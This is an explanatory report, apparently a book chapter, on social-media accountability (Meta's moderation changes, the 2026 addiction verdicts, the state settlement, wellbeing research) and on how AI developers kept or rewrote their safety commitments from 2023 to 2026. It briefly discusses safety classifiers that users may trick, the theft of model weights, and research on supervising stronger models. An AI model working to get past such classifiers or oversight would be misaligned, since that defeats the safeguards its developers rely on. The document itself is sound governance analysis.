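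On 7 January 2025, two weeks before Trump returned to office, Zuckerberg announced that Meta would end the third-party fact-checking it had begun in December 2016, starting in the United States. He said fact-checkers had been "too politically biased". Meta also relaxed its rules on subjects such as immigration and gender, and stopped using software to search for less serious violations, relying on user reports instead. Zuckerberg acknowledged that Meta would "catch less bad stuff" but said it would also remove fewer innocent posts. Mistaken removals were a real problem, since Meta estimated that they made up one or two of every ten.

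Meta replaced the fact-checkers with Community Notes, a system Twitter had developed. Users write corrections, and the software publishes a note only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it as helpful. This requirement makes the notes harder to dismiss as partisan but delays their publication. Isaac Slaughter and colleagues estimated in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (2025) that a note on X cut later reposts by about 46%. The reduction over a post's whole life was only about 12%, because most of the sharing happened before the note appeared.

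Meta's figures for the first quarter of 2025 suggest a modest change so far. The company reported about half as many enforcement mistakes in the United States as in the previous quarter. Bullying and harassment rose slightly, from 0.06–0.07% of views on Facebook to 0.07–0.08%. Meta was measuring the effects of its own policy, and outsiders had by then lost the tool that might have helped them check the figures.

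### The jury trials in Los Angeles and New Mexico

Section 230 had kept most complaints about social media away from juries. The plaintiffs who reached trial in 2026 avoided this barrier by suing over how the companies had designed and described their products. In Los Angeles, the judge told jurors to ignore the content the plaintiff had seen.

The plaintiff, a 20-year-old known as KGM, said she had started using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 9 and had been on social media "all day long" as a child (Huamani and Ortutay, *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable*, Associated Press, 2026). Her lawyers blamed endless feeds, videos that play automatically, and notifications. They also showed the jury documents in which Zuckerberg and other executives described efforts to attract and keep children and teenagers (*Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million*, Michigan Public, 2026). Meta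 pointed to a turbulent home life and said none of KGM's therapists had named social media as the cause. YouTube said its data showed that she watched Shorts, its endless feed of brief videos, for about a minute a day on average.

KGM had to prove only that the companies' negligence was a "substantial factor" in her problems, not that social media was the main cause. On 25 March, after more than 40 hours of deliberation, ten of the twelve jurors sided with her, one more than she needed. They found that both companies knew their design was dangerous, or likely to be dangerous, to minors and failed to warn of it adequately. The jury awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, and held Meta responsible for 70%. TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial.

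The sum is trivial for companies of this size, but lawyers on both sides were treating the case as a guide to what thousands of similar claims might be worth. In June the judge refused to overturn the verdict (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026), and both companies then appealed (Newsradio 600 KOGO, *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict*, 2026).

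A jury had reached a verdict in New Mexico's case against Meta the day before. The state accused the company of misleading people about the safety of its platforms and of exploiting children's inexperience. Investigators had opened accounts posing as children and recorded the sexual solicitations they received. According to the Associated Press' *New Mexico jury says Meta harms children's mental health and safety* (2026), jurors also considered specific public statements by Zuckerberg and Adam Mosseri, who runs Instagram.

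The state often used figures to show what Meta knew. According to Fortune (2026), staff had calculated that Zuckerberg's 2019 decision to encrypt Messenger by default would affect their ability to detect and report about 7.5 million cases of child sexual abuse material. A researcher had also flagged as many as 500,000 cases of child exploitation a day across Facebook and Instagram. The decision to encrypt was defensible, because encryption protects people's messages from criminals, governments and Meta itself, but Meta knew when it made the decision that abuse would be harder to detect.

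The jury found 75,000 violations and imposed the maximum of $5,000 for each, for a total of $375 million, according to the New Mexico Department of Justice. One juror, Linda Payton, said they had compromised on the number of teenagers affected but thought each child was worth the maximum. Meta's shares rose 5% in early after-hours trading.

Judge Bryan Biedscheid then held a second trial in May, without a jury, on whether Meta had created a public nuisance, a claim that governments more often bring against polluters. In his decision, *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (New Mexico Courts, 2026), he found that New Mexico was in a teenage mental health crisis and that Meta's platforms were "a significant contributing cause", as quoted by Tech Policy Press. The existence of other causes did not excuse the company. As IAPP, an association of privacy professionals,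 explains, he reasoned that someone who creates a nuisance must deal with the harm even if the people nearby were unusually vulnerable.

A New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund to address the harm. Under-18s in the state would be limited to 90 hours a month, or about three hours a day, and their accounts would hide the number of "likes" by default. Adults would not be able to message children they weren't connected to. The judge did not restrict automatic playback, infinite scrolling or recommendations, because competitors used them too and restricting only Meta would put it at a disadvantage. Sophia Choukas-Bradley, a psychologist at the University of Pittsburgh, said those features had played a very important part in problematic use (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026, *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*). Meta said it would appeal, and the order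 set no deadline for the changes.

### The $18 billion settlement

Twenty-nine states sued Meta together in federal court in 2023, alleging that it had designed Facebook and Instagram to encourage compulsive use by children, lied about the risks and collected data on under-13s without their parents' consent. In June 2026 a judge refused to decide the case in Meta's favour without a trial, according to the California Attorney General's *Ahead of Meta Trial, Attorney General Bonta Secures Critical Win* (2026). The trial opened in Oakland on 18 August. The Daily Journal reported that jurors had heard from two whistleblowers and a psychologist, and that Mosseri had just begun testifying.

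On 26 August Meta settled with 48 states, and the judge approved the deal the same day (Law360, *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*). Officials and reporters put the total at between $17 billion and $18 billion, payable over ten years. *Meta reaches landmark $18 billion settlement with states* (Ortutay, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that about $5.3 billion of this depends on YouTube and TikTok adopting similar protections and paying the same amount between them. The other $12 billion to $13 billion is certain. Meta's revenue in 2025 was $201 billion, so even the full sum would cost it less than 1% of that each year.

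The product changes are more substantial. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists the main terms for users under 18:

- a default limit of two hours a day and a block from midnight to 6am, which only a parent can lift
- no notifications by default at night or during school hours
- no display of "like" counts and no cosmetic surgery filters
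- the option of a feed that isn't personalised
- a reply within six hours to 90% of teenagers' reports of harmful content

Meta must also check ages more effectively, pay for an independent auditor who can take concerns to the states, and stop making misleading statements about safety. If other platforms agree to similar terms, the daily limit falls to one hour and the night block runs from 10pm to 7am.

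The filter ban reverses Zuckerberg's 2020 decision, but the evidence for some of the other terms is weaker. Facebook had tested hiding "like" counts in Project Daisy, and its researchers reported no change in overall measures of wellbeing. Time limits have worked poorly when teenagers can override them. Documents disclosed in Kentucky's lawsuit against TikTok showed that the app's one-hour prompt reduced teenagers' average use from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107. Meta's limit should work better if Meta knows which users are children, because only a parent can remove it.

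Béjar, who had testified for the states, called the deal a significant milestone but objected that it "allows Meta to define harm". The Center for Digital Democracy's *Meta Settlement Reaches the Features, Not the Engine* (2026) objects more broadly that Meta still earns nearly all its money by selling advertisers the attention its designs capture. An unpersonalised feed partly addresses this, but teenagers have to choose it, and few people change their settings.

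New Mexico and Florida stayed out of the settlement. If New Mexico's two awards survive appeal, the state will receive about $940 million, roughly ten times as much per resident as California. Florida's attorney general called the settlement's payments "peanuts". The other states got protections within months instead of after years of appeals, but gave up a jury verdict on whether their allegations were true. Meta still faces claims from individuals and school districts.

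### How far researchers have established the harm

Some of these harms can be linked to a platform without a statistical study. If an adult uses Instagram to find a child and blackmails the child with sexual images, the platform clearly played a part, though its share of the blame may be unclear. It is much harder to establish whether ordinary use makes people unhappy or divides them politically, because unhappy people may use social media more.

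Hunt Allcott, Luca Braghieri and colleagues addressed that problem with an experiment in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020). They asked 2,743 American Facebook users how much money they would want to give up the site for four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. Of these users, 61% would do it for less than $102, and the researchers paid a random subset of that group to deactivate their accounts. Deactivation freed about an hour a day and improved wellbeing by 0.09 standard deviations, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. It also reduced political polarisation by 0.16 standard deviations, but people knew less about the news.

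Allcott and a larger team later worked with Meta on two bigger experiments with more than 35,000 people before the 2020 election. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (2025) compared people who deactivated their accounts for six weeks with people who did so for one. Staying off longer improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.06 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.04 for Instagram. The Instagram effect seemed to come mainly from women under 25, although the researchers treated that result as exploratory.

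These averages are small, but an average of 0.06 standard deviations could mean that everyone felt very slightly better, or that 6% of people improved by a full standard deviation and the rest not at all. Harm to a minority like that would be serious, and it would be consistent with both the small averages and the testimony in Los Angeles. The experiments covered only adults, so they don't show how many children might be in such a minority.

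Facebook reached American colleges at different times between 2004 and 2006. In *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022), Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin compared changes in students' mental health at colleges that had just received it with changes at colleges still waiting. They used Facebook's opening dates at 775 colleges and several years of a large student health survey. Facebook's arrival worsened an index of mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, which they estimated was about 22% of the effect of losing a job. The results suggested that this happened because students compared themselves unfavourably with others.

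Nearly all of this expansion happened before News Feed existed. Profiles and photographs alone apparently did some harm, so making a company fix its ranking might leave that part of the harm in place. The earliest version of Facebook may also have been slightly bad for its users, though hardly anyone thought it dangerous at the time.

Large studies of younger teenagers have produced conflicting results. Jason Nagata and colleagues followed nearly 12,000 American children from the age of 9 or 10 for *Social Media Use and Depressive Symptoms During Early Adolescence* (2025). When a child's use rose above its usual level, depressive symptoms tended to be higher a year later, but higher symptoms did not predict more use. Qiqi Cheng and colleagues at the University of Manchester followed about 25,000 pupils aged 11 to 14 over three school years and reported in 2026 that heavier use did not predict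 later anxiety or depression. Both studies were observational and relied largely on children's reports of their own use.

Specialists disagree about what this evidence shows. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues in *The Anxious Generation* (2024) that phones and social media are a major cause of the rise in teenage mental illness since the early 2010s. Candice Odgers, who studies adolescent development, replied in a *Nature* review that he was mistaking correlation for cause, and that troubled teenagers may use the platforms more. A committee of the US National Academies had concluded in 2023 that the research did not show social media changing adolescents' health across the population, though it did not conclude that the platforms were safe.

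Haidt argues that experiments on individuals understate the benefit of a whole group leaving social media, because a girl who leaves Instagram while her friends stay is cut off from them. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues tested a version of this idea in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023). College students wanted an average of $59 to give up TikTok for four weeks, but would have paid $28 to have everyone at their college, themselves included, give it up. If these answers are accurate, heavy use is poor evidence that people are glad a service exists. The study of Facebook's arrival at colleges avoids the problem Haidt describes, because whole campuses got access at once. It found an effect of about the same size as the experiments on individuals did, which counts somewhat against his argument.

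Evidence on political harm has changed more in the last two years. During the 2020 election, Andrew Guess and colleagues worked with Meta to study about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users, some of whom were given a chronological feed for three months. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), they reported that these people spent much less time on the platforms. They saw fewer uncivil posts on Facebook but more posts from untrustworthy sources, and their polarisation did not measurably change. Brendan Nyhan and colleagues reduced content from like-minded sources by about a third for another 23,000 users, and this did not change their attitudes either.

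Meta presented these results as evidence that its algorithms do not cause polarisation, but the results did not support so broad a claim. The study lasted only three months, and users had already spent years on ranked feeds. Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that Meta had introduced emergency measures against misinformation during the study, so the ordinary feed contained less misinformation than usual. Michael Wagner, whom the project had appointed as an independent observer, called the arrangement "independence by permission", because Meta's staff knew what data existed and the academics had to ask them.

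Two newer teams studied X without the company's help. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues built a browser extension that moved posts expressing hostility to political opponents up or down the feeds of 1,256 people for ten days in 2024. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025) found that this changed people's warmth towards the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale, which the paper compares with roughly three years of ordinary change in American opinion.

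In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Germain Gauthier and colleagues assigned nearly 5,000 American users to a ranked or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. People who switched to the ranked feed became more conservative on several current issues, but those who switched away from it did not become less conservative. The ranked feed had led users to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after switching to the chronological feed. That may be why the 2020 experiments, which turned ranking off for people who had used it for years, found so little effect.

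## 2023 to August 2026: what AI developers did with their safety commitments

Social media companies made few promises about their ranking software that anyone could check later. AI developers made dozens of promises about safety, some with numbers and dates, so we can check what became of them. The AI developers kept a fair number, but when a promise could have forced them to stop, they usually rewrote it before they had to act on it.

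### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. OpenAI gave the team four years and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had "secured to date". That amount was fixed while OpenAI was acquiring computers very quickly, so the team's share of the total would shrink. If OpenAI had 100 units in July 2023 and 1,000 by 2027, the team's 20 units would be 2% of the total.

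In May 2024 Fortune reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and that the team never came near its 20%. The team still did some useful work. In one experiment, published in December 2023, researchers used a model about as capable as GPT-2 to supervise the training of GPT-4, as a stand-in for people supervising AI smarter than themselves. On language tasks, GPT-4 performed at close to the level of GPT-3.5, which was well above its supervisor's level but below what it was capable of.

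Sutskever and Leike resigned that month. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had struggled to get computing power. OpenAI then moved the remaining staff into other groups, ten months into the four-year period. Few people were better placed than Sutskever to secure resources for safety work, since he was a co-founder and the company's chief scientist, and had been a director when OpenAI made the promise.

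### The dismissal of Sam Altman

By then OpenAI's staff had already seen what happened when its directors used their strongest power, dismissing the chief executive. The founders had given the nonprofit's board full control so that it could put the mission ahead of investors. On 17 November 2023 four of the six directors, Sutskever, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, dismissed Altman. They said he had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with them, but gave no examples.

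The directors had the legal right to fire Altman, but they needed the company to survive his removal. Employees were about to sell some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and a collapse would have made those shares worth far less. Microsoft offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Sutskever, who by then regretted the decision, signed it too. Within five days Altman had his job back, and D'Angelo was the only one of the four directors who stayed on the board.

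There is little evidence that this was a fight between caution and profit, though people often describe it that way. Toner later said that the directors had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter, and that Altman had given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. WilmerHale, a law firm hired by the new board, concluded in March 2024 that the old board had acted because trust had broken down, not because of worries about product safety or the pace of development. OpenAI published only a summary of that review. In a 2025 deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit, Sutskever confirmed that he had sent fellow directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying.

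So nobody learned whether the board would have stopped a dangerous model. The week did show that directors who held no shares could not overrule employees who did. In 2019 the founders had taken care to protect the board from investors, but not from their own employees, whose wealth by 2023 depended on the same share price.

### OpenAI's restructuring

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning its business into a public benefit corporation in which the nonprofit would own shares but give up control. Musk and former employees objected. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, had to decide whether to oppose the plan. After talks with them, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control.

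The company completed the change that October. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints and can remove the company's directors. At first, the foundation owned about 26% of the company, Microsoft owned about 27%, and employees and other investors owned the rest.

The main commitment dropped was the cap on investors' returns. Under the 2019 design, everything above the cap would have gone to the nonprofit, so if profits were enormous, it would have received nearly all of the money. The Foundation now gains only in proportion to its shares, though it gets some extra shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. If AGI makes one company extremely rich, which is the scenario the founders said they had in mind, this is a large concession to investors.

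The safety provisions survived better. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can hold back a release, and the attorneys general obtained a commitment that directors would consider only the mission, not shareholders' interests, on safety and security questions. On paper that is stricter than Anthropic's charter, which asks directors to balance the mission against shareholders' interests. However, most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so they largely oversee themselves. OpenAI's leaders had also proposed ending the nonprofit's control, and they changed their minds while negotiating with the attorneys general, two elected officials who had the power to sue.

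### How a safety framework works

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the first published safety framework, consists largely of if-then rules linking dangerous capabilities to protections. Anthropic (2023) grouped the protections into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous germs. Level 2 covered the models of the time, and level 3 was for models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophe.

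Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) requires staff to give a model a full set of tests if its training used at least four times as much effective computing power as the last model they fully tested, or if six months' worth of smaller improvements have accumulated. They check the model against capability thresholds. One of these is the ability to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. If staff can't show that the model is well below the threshold, they have to treat the model as though it had crossed it.

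That triggers the level 3 safeguards for deployment and security. The deployment safeguards have to withstand persistent attempts to misuse the model. The security safeguards have to stop criminals and other non-state attackers from stealing the model's weights, the numbers set in training, because a thief could run a stolen copy without the other protections. Staff must also check that the model doesn't need level 4.

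Anthropic went through this procedure in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4. It had not established that the model could help a novice make a biological weapon, but it could no longer rule this out, so it activated the level 3 safeguards when it released the model. The most visible were classifiers, separate software that reads users' requests and the model's answers and blocks material about making such weapons. Anthropic (2026) says that the policy led it to build better classifiers than it otherwise would have, and that some competitors adopted similar ones. This is the best example so far of a founder's fear becoming a written rule that then changed a product. The drawbacks are that classifiers use computing power and sometimes block legitimate questions from biologists.

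But Anthropic had changed its rules shortly beforehand. In 2023 it promised to define the tests for level 4 before training any level 3 model. It dropped that promise on 31 March 2025, according to the list of changes in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), on the grounds that dangerous capabilities don't arrive in neat levels. On 14 May, about a week before releasing Claude Opus 4, it decided that level 3 security didn't have to protect against sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that few employees could steal a model, and that people were more likely to get the dangerous knowledge by tricking the classifiers. Both arguments are sensible, but when a company revises its requirements just before it has to meet them, outsiders can't be sure whether the arguments led to the changes or were found afterward to justify them.

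### The conditions for pausing

In the original policy, Anthropic committed to stop scaling up its models, or delay releasing them, "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply" with the safety procedures. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a submission to the British government, it called this commitment "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy. It added in a footnote that even if other companies' language models might already pose a catastrophic risk, this "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to".

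Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy always included an exception, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, traces how it widened. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor recklessly heading for a global catastrophe. From October 2024, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if any other developer was about to pass one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent protections.

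On 24 February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and removed the general commitment to pause. It now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and of the industry-wide measures it writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". As of July 2026, it promises to delay a model on safety grounds in two situations:

- Anthropic has a clear lead. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
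- There is strong evidence that every competitor at the same level can make such a case. Anthropic will then delay until its own protections are at least as good.

Both promises apply only to "highly capable" models, which roughly means models that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive price or double the pace of AI progress. Neither covers the situation Anthropic's founders have warned about for years, in which several companies are level with one another and at least one of them is careless. In that situation, the company promises only that it "would strongly consider" a pause, a commitment it did not add until April.

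Anthropic's main argument is that if a careful developer stops while careless ones carry on, the careless ones set the pace and the careful one can no longer do safety research at the frontier. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, telling Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The company also had practical reasons. Its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it couldn't argue that the risk was low, but the tests were too crude to prove that it was high. A proper laboratory trial took so long that stronger models had appeared before it finished. The highest security standard, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, was "currently not possible" to meet, according to the research organisation that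 defined it.

The argument has the same form as Altman's in 2015, when he reasoned that since nobody could stop AI, careful people should build it. It may be right, but every company in the race, including the careless ones, can make it equally well by pointing to the others.

Williams and Freund, who study AI governance at the research group GovAI, disliked the change at first but came to support it, with reservations. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. They also point out that the old policy gave the company a reason to deny that a model had crossed a threshold, since admitting it could mean stopping. A company has less reason to deceive itself about the risk if it will continue either way. In place of the old commitment, Anthropic now publishes regular Risk Reports, which cover some models it uses only internally and explain why it went ahead. But a report that calls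 the risk unacceptable and justifies proceeding anyway will alarm governments much less than a leading company stopping work would.

The change also lost Anthropic some trust. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, conceded in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it had been easy to get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", and, in the version posted on Less Wrong, that "Anthropic is responsible for that". A reader replied there that Anthropic employees had described the policy in those terms more than a dozen times, and had offered it as the firm promise people could hold the company to, in contrast to vaguer talk about not advancing AI capabilities. The employees probably believed what they were saying, but it soon stopped being true.

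Other developers have also loosened their commitments. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies pledged to publish safety frameworks, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below the limits they had set. In April 2025 OpenAI allowed itself to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) judged that Google DeepMind had effectively voided its earlier commitments to pause and that Meta had backslid on its own commitments. They also noted that OpenAI's leaders can overrule its internal Safety Advisory Group, and that it was unclear who at Google DeepMind could halt a release without its executives' agreement.

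By the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had each endorsed having the option of a pause, and Demis Hassabis had voiced support for one. All three attached the condition that companies in several countries, including China, stop together on terms everyone could verify, and none offered to stop first.

Some developers also dropped their promises about military work. Google had accepted a ban on military uses when it bought DeepMind, but in February 2025 it withdrew its public pledge not to build AI for weapons. Hassabis co-wrote the blog post explaining the decision. OpenAI had dropped its own ban on military uses a year earlier. Anthropic also took on defence work but kept two limits, on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and later lost the government's business because of them.

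### Claude Mythos Preview

The most striking act of restraint in this period was Anthropic's decision in spring 2026 to keep a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release, which it made largely outside the written rules. Anthropic had found that the model could discover unknown flaws in software and write working attacks on them without human guidance. It found thousands of flaws across virtually every major operating system and web browser, and some runs cost less than $50. A criminal with such a tool could do enormous damage before anyone could repair the software, so Anthropic gave access only to selected organisations that could use it to find and fix their own flaws.

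The Responsible Scaling Policy had no threshold for hacking that would have required Anthropic to hold back its best model because of cyberattacks. The 2025 version listed cyber operations only as something to keep under assessment, and mentioned tiered access as a possible response. Anthropic removed even that reference in the February 2026 rewrite, within months of holding back the model. Williams and Freund guessed that the company had removed it because it no longer thought such attacks likely to be catastrophic.

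This reflects well on Anthropic's judgement but poorly on frameworks, which are meant to settle such matters before a company has money at stake. Anthropic also benefited commercially to some extent from the restriction, because large organisations wanted access and the publicity was extraordinary. Still, it gave up much more than OpenAI did by delaying GPT-2 in 2019, and the harm it sought to prevent was much less speculative. In June 2026 Anthropic released a successor with added safeguards, Claude Fable 5, and within days the US Commerce Department ordered it suspended on national security grounds. No platform company in the earlier history held back a product and then had the government hold one back in the same year.

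### Scores for the White House commitments

Anyone who follows individual promises can pick the examples that suit their argument, so a few groups have tried to score companies systematically instead. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Among other things, they promised to have outsiders test their models, protect the model weights, develop ways of marking AI-generated material and report on what their systems could and couldn't do. Nine more companies, not including xAI, joined later.

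*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies on their public disclosures, using a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over 50%. Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

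A company with excellent security that chose not to describe it would get the same zero as a company with no security. The scores measure whether a company has shown that it kept its promises. That is a fair test of voluntary promises, because a promise nobody can check gives the public very little. But the method favours companies that publish a lot, and OpenAI's 83% doesn't account for its promise about the Superalignment team, which wasn't among the eight that were scored.

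### Testing the comparison inside the industry

The AI industry is a fairer test than social media of whether early warnings predict good behaviour, because its companies sell similar products at the same time under the same laws. The founders of Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepMind and xAI all warned of catastrophe early, while Mark Zuckerberg dismissed the worry. If early warnings do predict good behaviour, Meta should have behaved worst of the five companies.

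The July 2026 AI Safety Index, from the Future of Life Institute, is the broadest attempt to compare the developers. The institute collected evidence up to 3 June on nine companies, using 37 indicators in six areas, and sent the companies a survey, which five completed. Seven outside specialists then graded each company from A+ to F in each area they reviewed, weighing the indicators as they thought best. The institute averaged the grades, counting an A as 4.0. Anthropic scored 2.66, OpenAI 2.28, Google DeepMind 2.01, Meta 1.32 and xAI 0.65. Mistral, from France, and the Chinese companies Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek all scored below 0.9.

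This result is partly circular, because a company can earn marks by warning people about risk. One of the six areas, Information Sharing, includes an indicator for whether a company's leaders publicly acknowledge catastrophic risks, and another for whether the company endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until it is safe. The reviewers graded each area as a whole, so warnings have no separate score, but each area's grade can be examined on its own. The two areas that come closest to measuring conduct are Risk Assessment, which covers the tests a company ran on its main models, and Current Harms, which covers how its products behave and what damage they have done.

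| Developer | What its founder said early on | Risk Assessment | Current Harms | Information Sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Warned of catastrophe | C+ | B- | B+ |
| OpenAI | Warned of catastrophe | C+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | Warned of catastrophe | C+ | C | B- |
| Meta | Dismissed the fear | D+ | D- | D+ |
| xAI | Warned of catastrophe | D- | F | D |

Leaving out the grades for public statements doesn't change the order. Converting the letter grades in the two conduct columns back to numbers and averaging them gives Anthropic 2.5, OpenAI and Google DeepMind 2.15 each, Meta 1.0 and xAI 0.35. So the leaders aren't ahead merely because they talk about danger, although the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI comes entirely from Current Harms.

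But xAI ranks lower than Musk's early warnings would lead one to expect. He was calling AI humanity's "biggest existential threat" in 2014, before OpenAI existed, as the Future of Life Institute recorded in an earlier edition. The reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, and no procedure that would connect a dangerous test result to a decision about release. The company published a draft safety framework in February 2025 and promised a final one within three months, but took about six. Hostility towards Musk doesn't easily explain these findings, since he gave the institute $10 million in 2015. Meta, whose founder thought the worry overblown, did better than xAI on both measures of conduct. Alibaba Cloud, whose leaders have rarely spoken in public about extreme risks, got a C- in Current Harms, a higher grade than either xAI or Meta.

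The four companies whose founders had warned early about AI risk therefore finished first, second, third and seventh out of nine. With so few companies, even one exception, xAI, weakens the pattern considerably. Plausibly, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind recruited people who shared their founders' fear and gave them jobs testing models, while xAI mostly did not. If so, the founders' warnings mattered mainly because they attracted those recruits. xAI's youth explains less than it might seem to, because Anthropic had published its first framework by the time it was two and a half, and xAI was about three when the reviewers graded it.

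The grades may be unreliable for several reasons. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic risk and that several of its reviewers share that concern, so they may go easier on companies that take it as seriously. Mistral objected that the method penalises developers who let others download and adapt their models, because the customer then adds the safeguards. That objection would also apply to much of Meta's past work. The reviewers also had to trust what companies reported about themselves. In July 2025 another nonprofit, SaferAI, scored companies' published frameworks and risk management, and its scores were closer together: 35% for Anthropic, 33% for OpenAI, 22% for Meta, 20% for Google DeepMind and 18% for xAI. Meta scored slightly higher than Google DeepMind, even though Google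 DeepMind's founders had warned early about risk.

Even a top ranking means little in absolute terms. No company ran a human uplift trial on the model the reviewers examined. Such a trial compares how well people manage a dangerous task with and without the AI's help. Almost no company had a truly independent review of its safety tests. OpenAI disclosed that some outside testing finished only after its staff had been using the model widely for a while. On preparedness for the extreme risks the founders had warned about, Anthropic and OpenAI got a D+, Google DeepMind a D and every other company an F. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and one of the reviewers, told the Future of Life Institute that companies were now planning to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". Russell has long warned about AI and may be putting it strongly, but he fairly describes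 what the new conditions for pausing would allow.

### Lobbying over binding rules

If competition prevents companies from keeping their promises, they should welcome a law that binds all of them, so their lobbying is a useful check on the collective action argument. A founder who says "I would stop if the others had to" can show that they mean it by asking legislators to require every company to stop.

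OpenAI's record here is poor. In May 2023 Altman asked the US Senate to license the most powerful models. A month later Time reported, from documents it had obtained, that OpenAI had privately lobbied European officials to keep general-purpose systems such as its own from automatically counting as high risk under the EU's AI Act. Two years later Altman told Congress that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI. The European rules weren't the same as a licence, and Altman may have changed his mind, but by then OpenAI also had a great deal to lose from a licensing system.

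The first serious fight was over SB 1047, a bill that California state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. It would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. The state could have sued over disasters, such as mass casualties or damage of at least $500 million.

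OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. OpenAI argued that it would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that such rules should come from the federal government, though Congress had no comparable bill close to passing. In July Anthropic asked for changes that would considerably weaken the bill, including removing the state's power to penalise a developer before any harm had happened. Legislators accepted many of them, and in August Dario Amodei wrote to the governor, Gavin Newsom, that the bill's benefits now probably outweighed its costs. Musk endorsed the bill a few days later, describing the decision as "a tough call". Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, objecting that it singled out expensive models whether or not they were used for anything risky.

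In this one case, Musk's position was consistent with his decade of warnings, but his company's safety work was not. He gave up very little by taking that position, although the law would have applied to xAI too. Meta's leaders didn't believe in the danger the law addressed, so the company's opposition was at least consistent.

California tried again with SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after the veto. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework, report serious safety incidents to the state, and not punish employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risk. Fines go up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic endorsed the bill before it passed. OpenAI had written to Newsom suggesting that California treat companies as compliant if they met federal or European standards instead. The law omits the earlier bill's audits and liability for disasters.

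SB 53 gives frameworks some legal force, but it leaves developers free to write their own and to change them if they publish the reasons. This creates a slightly perverse incentive, because a company now risks a fine if it breaks an ambitious promise in its framework, but not if it deletes the promise first. Anthropic rewrote its safety commitments in February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect. There is no particular reason to think the law prompted the rewrite, since Anthropic keeps a separate document for meeting its legal duties, but other companies will be able to see the incentive.

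In 2025 the EU asked AI developers to sign a voluntary code of practice that explains how to comply with its AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed all of it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign any of it. This result supports the theory that early warnings matter better than most of the other results here do, because the only company that refused entirely was run by the only founder who had dismissed the danger.

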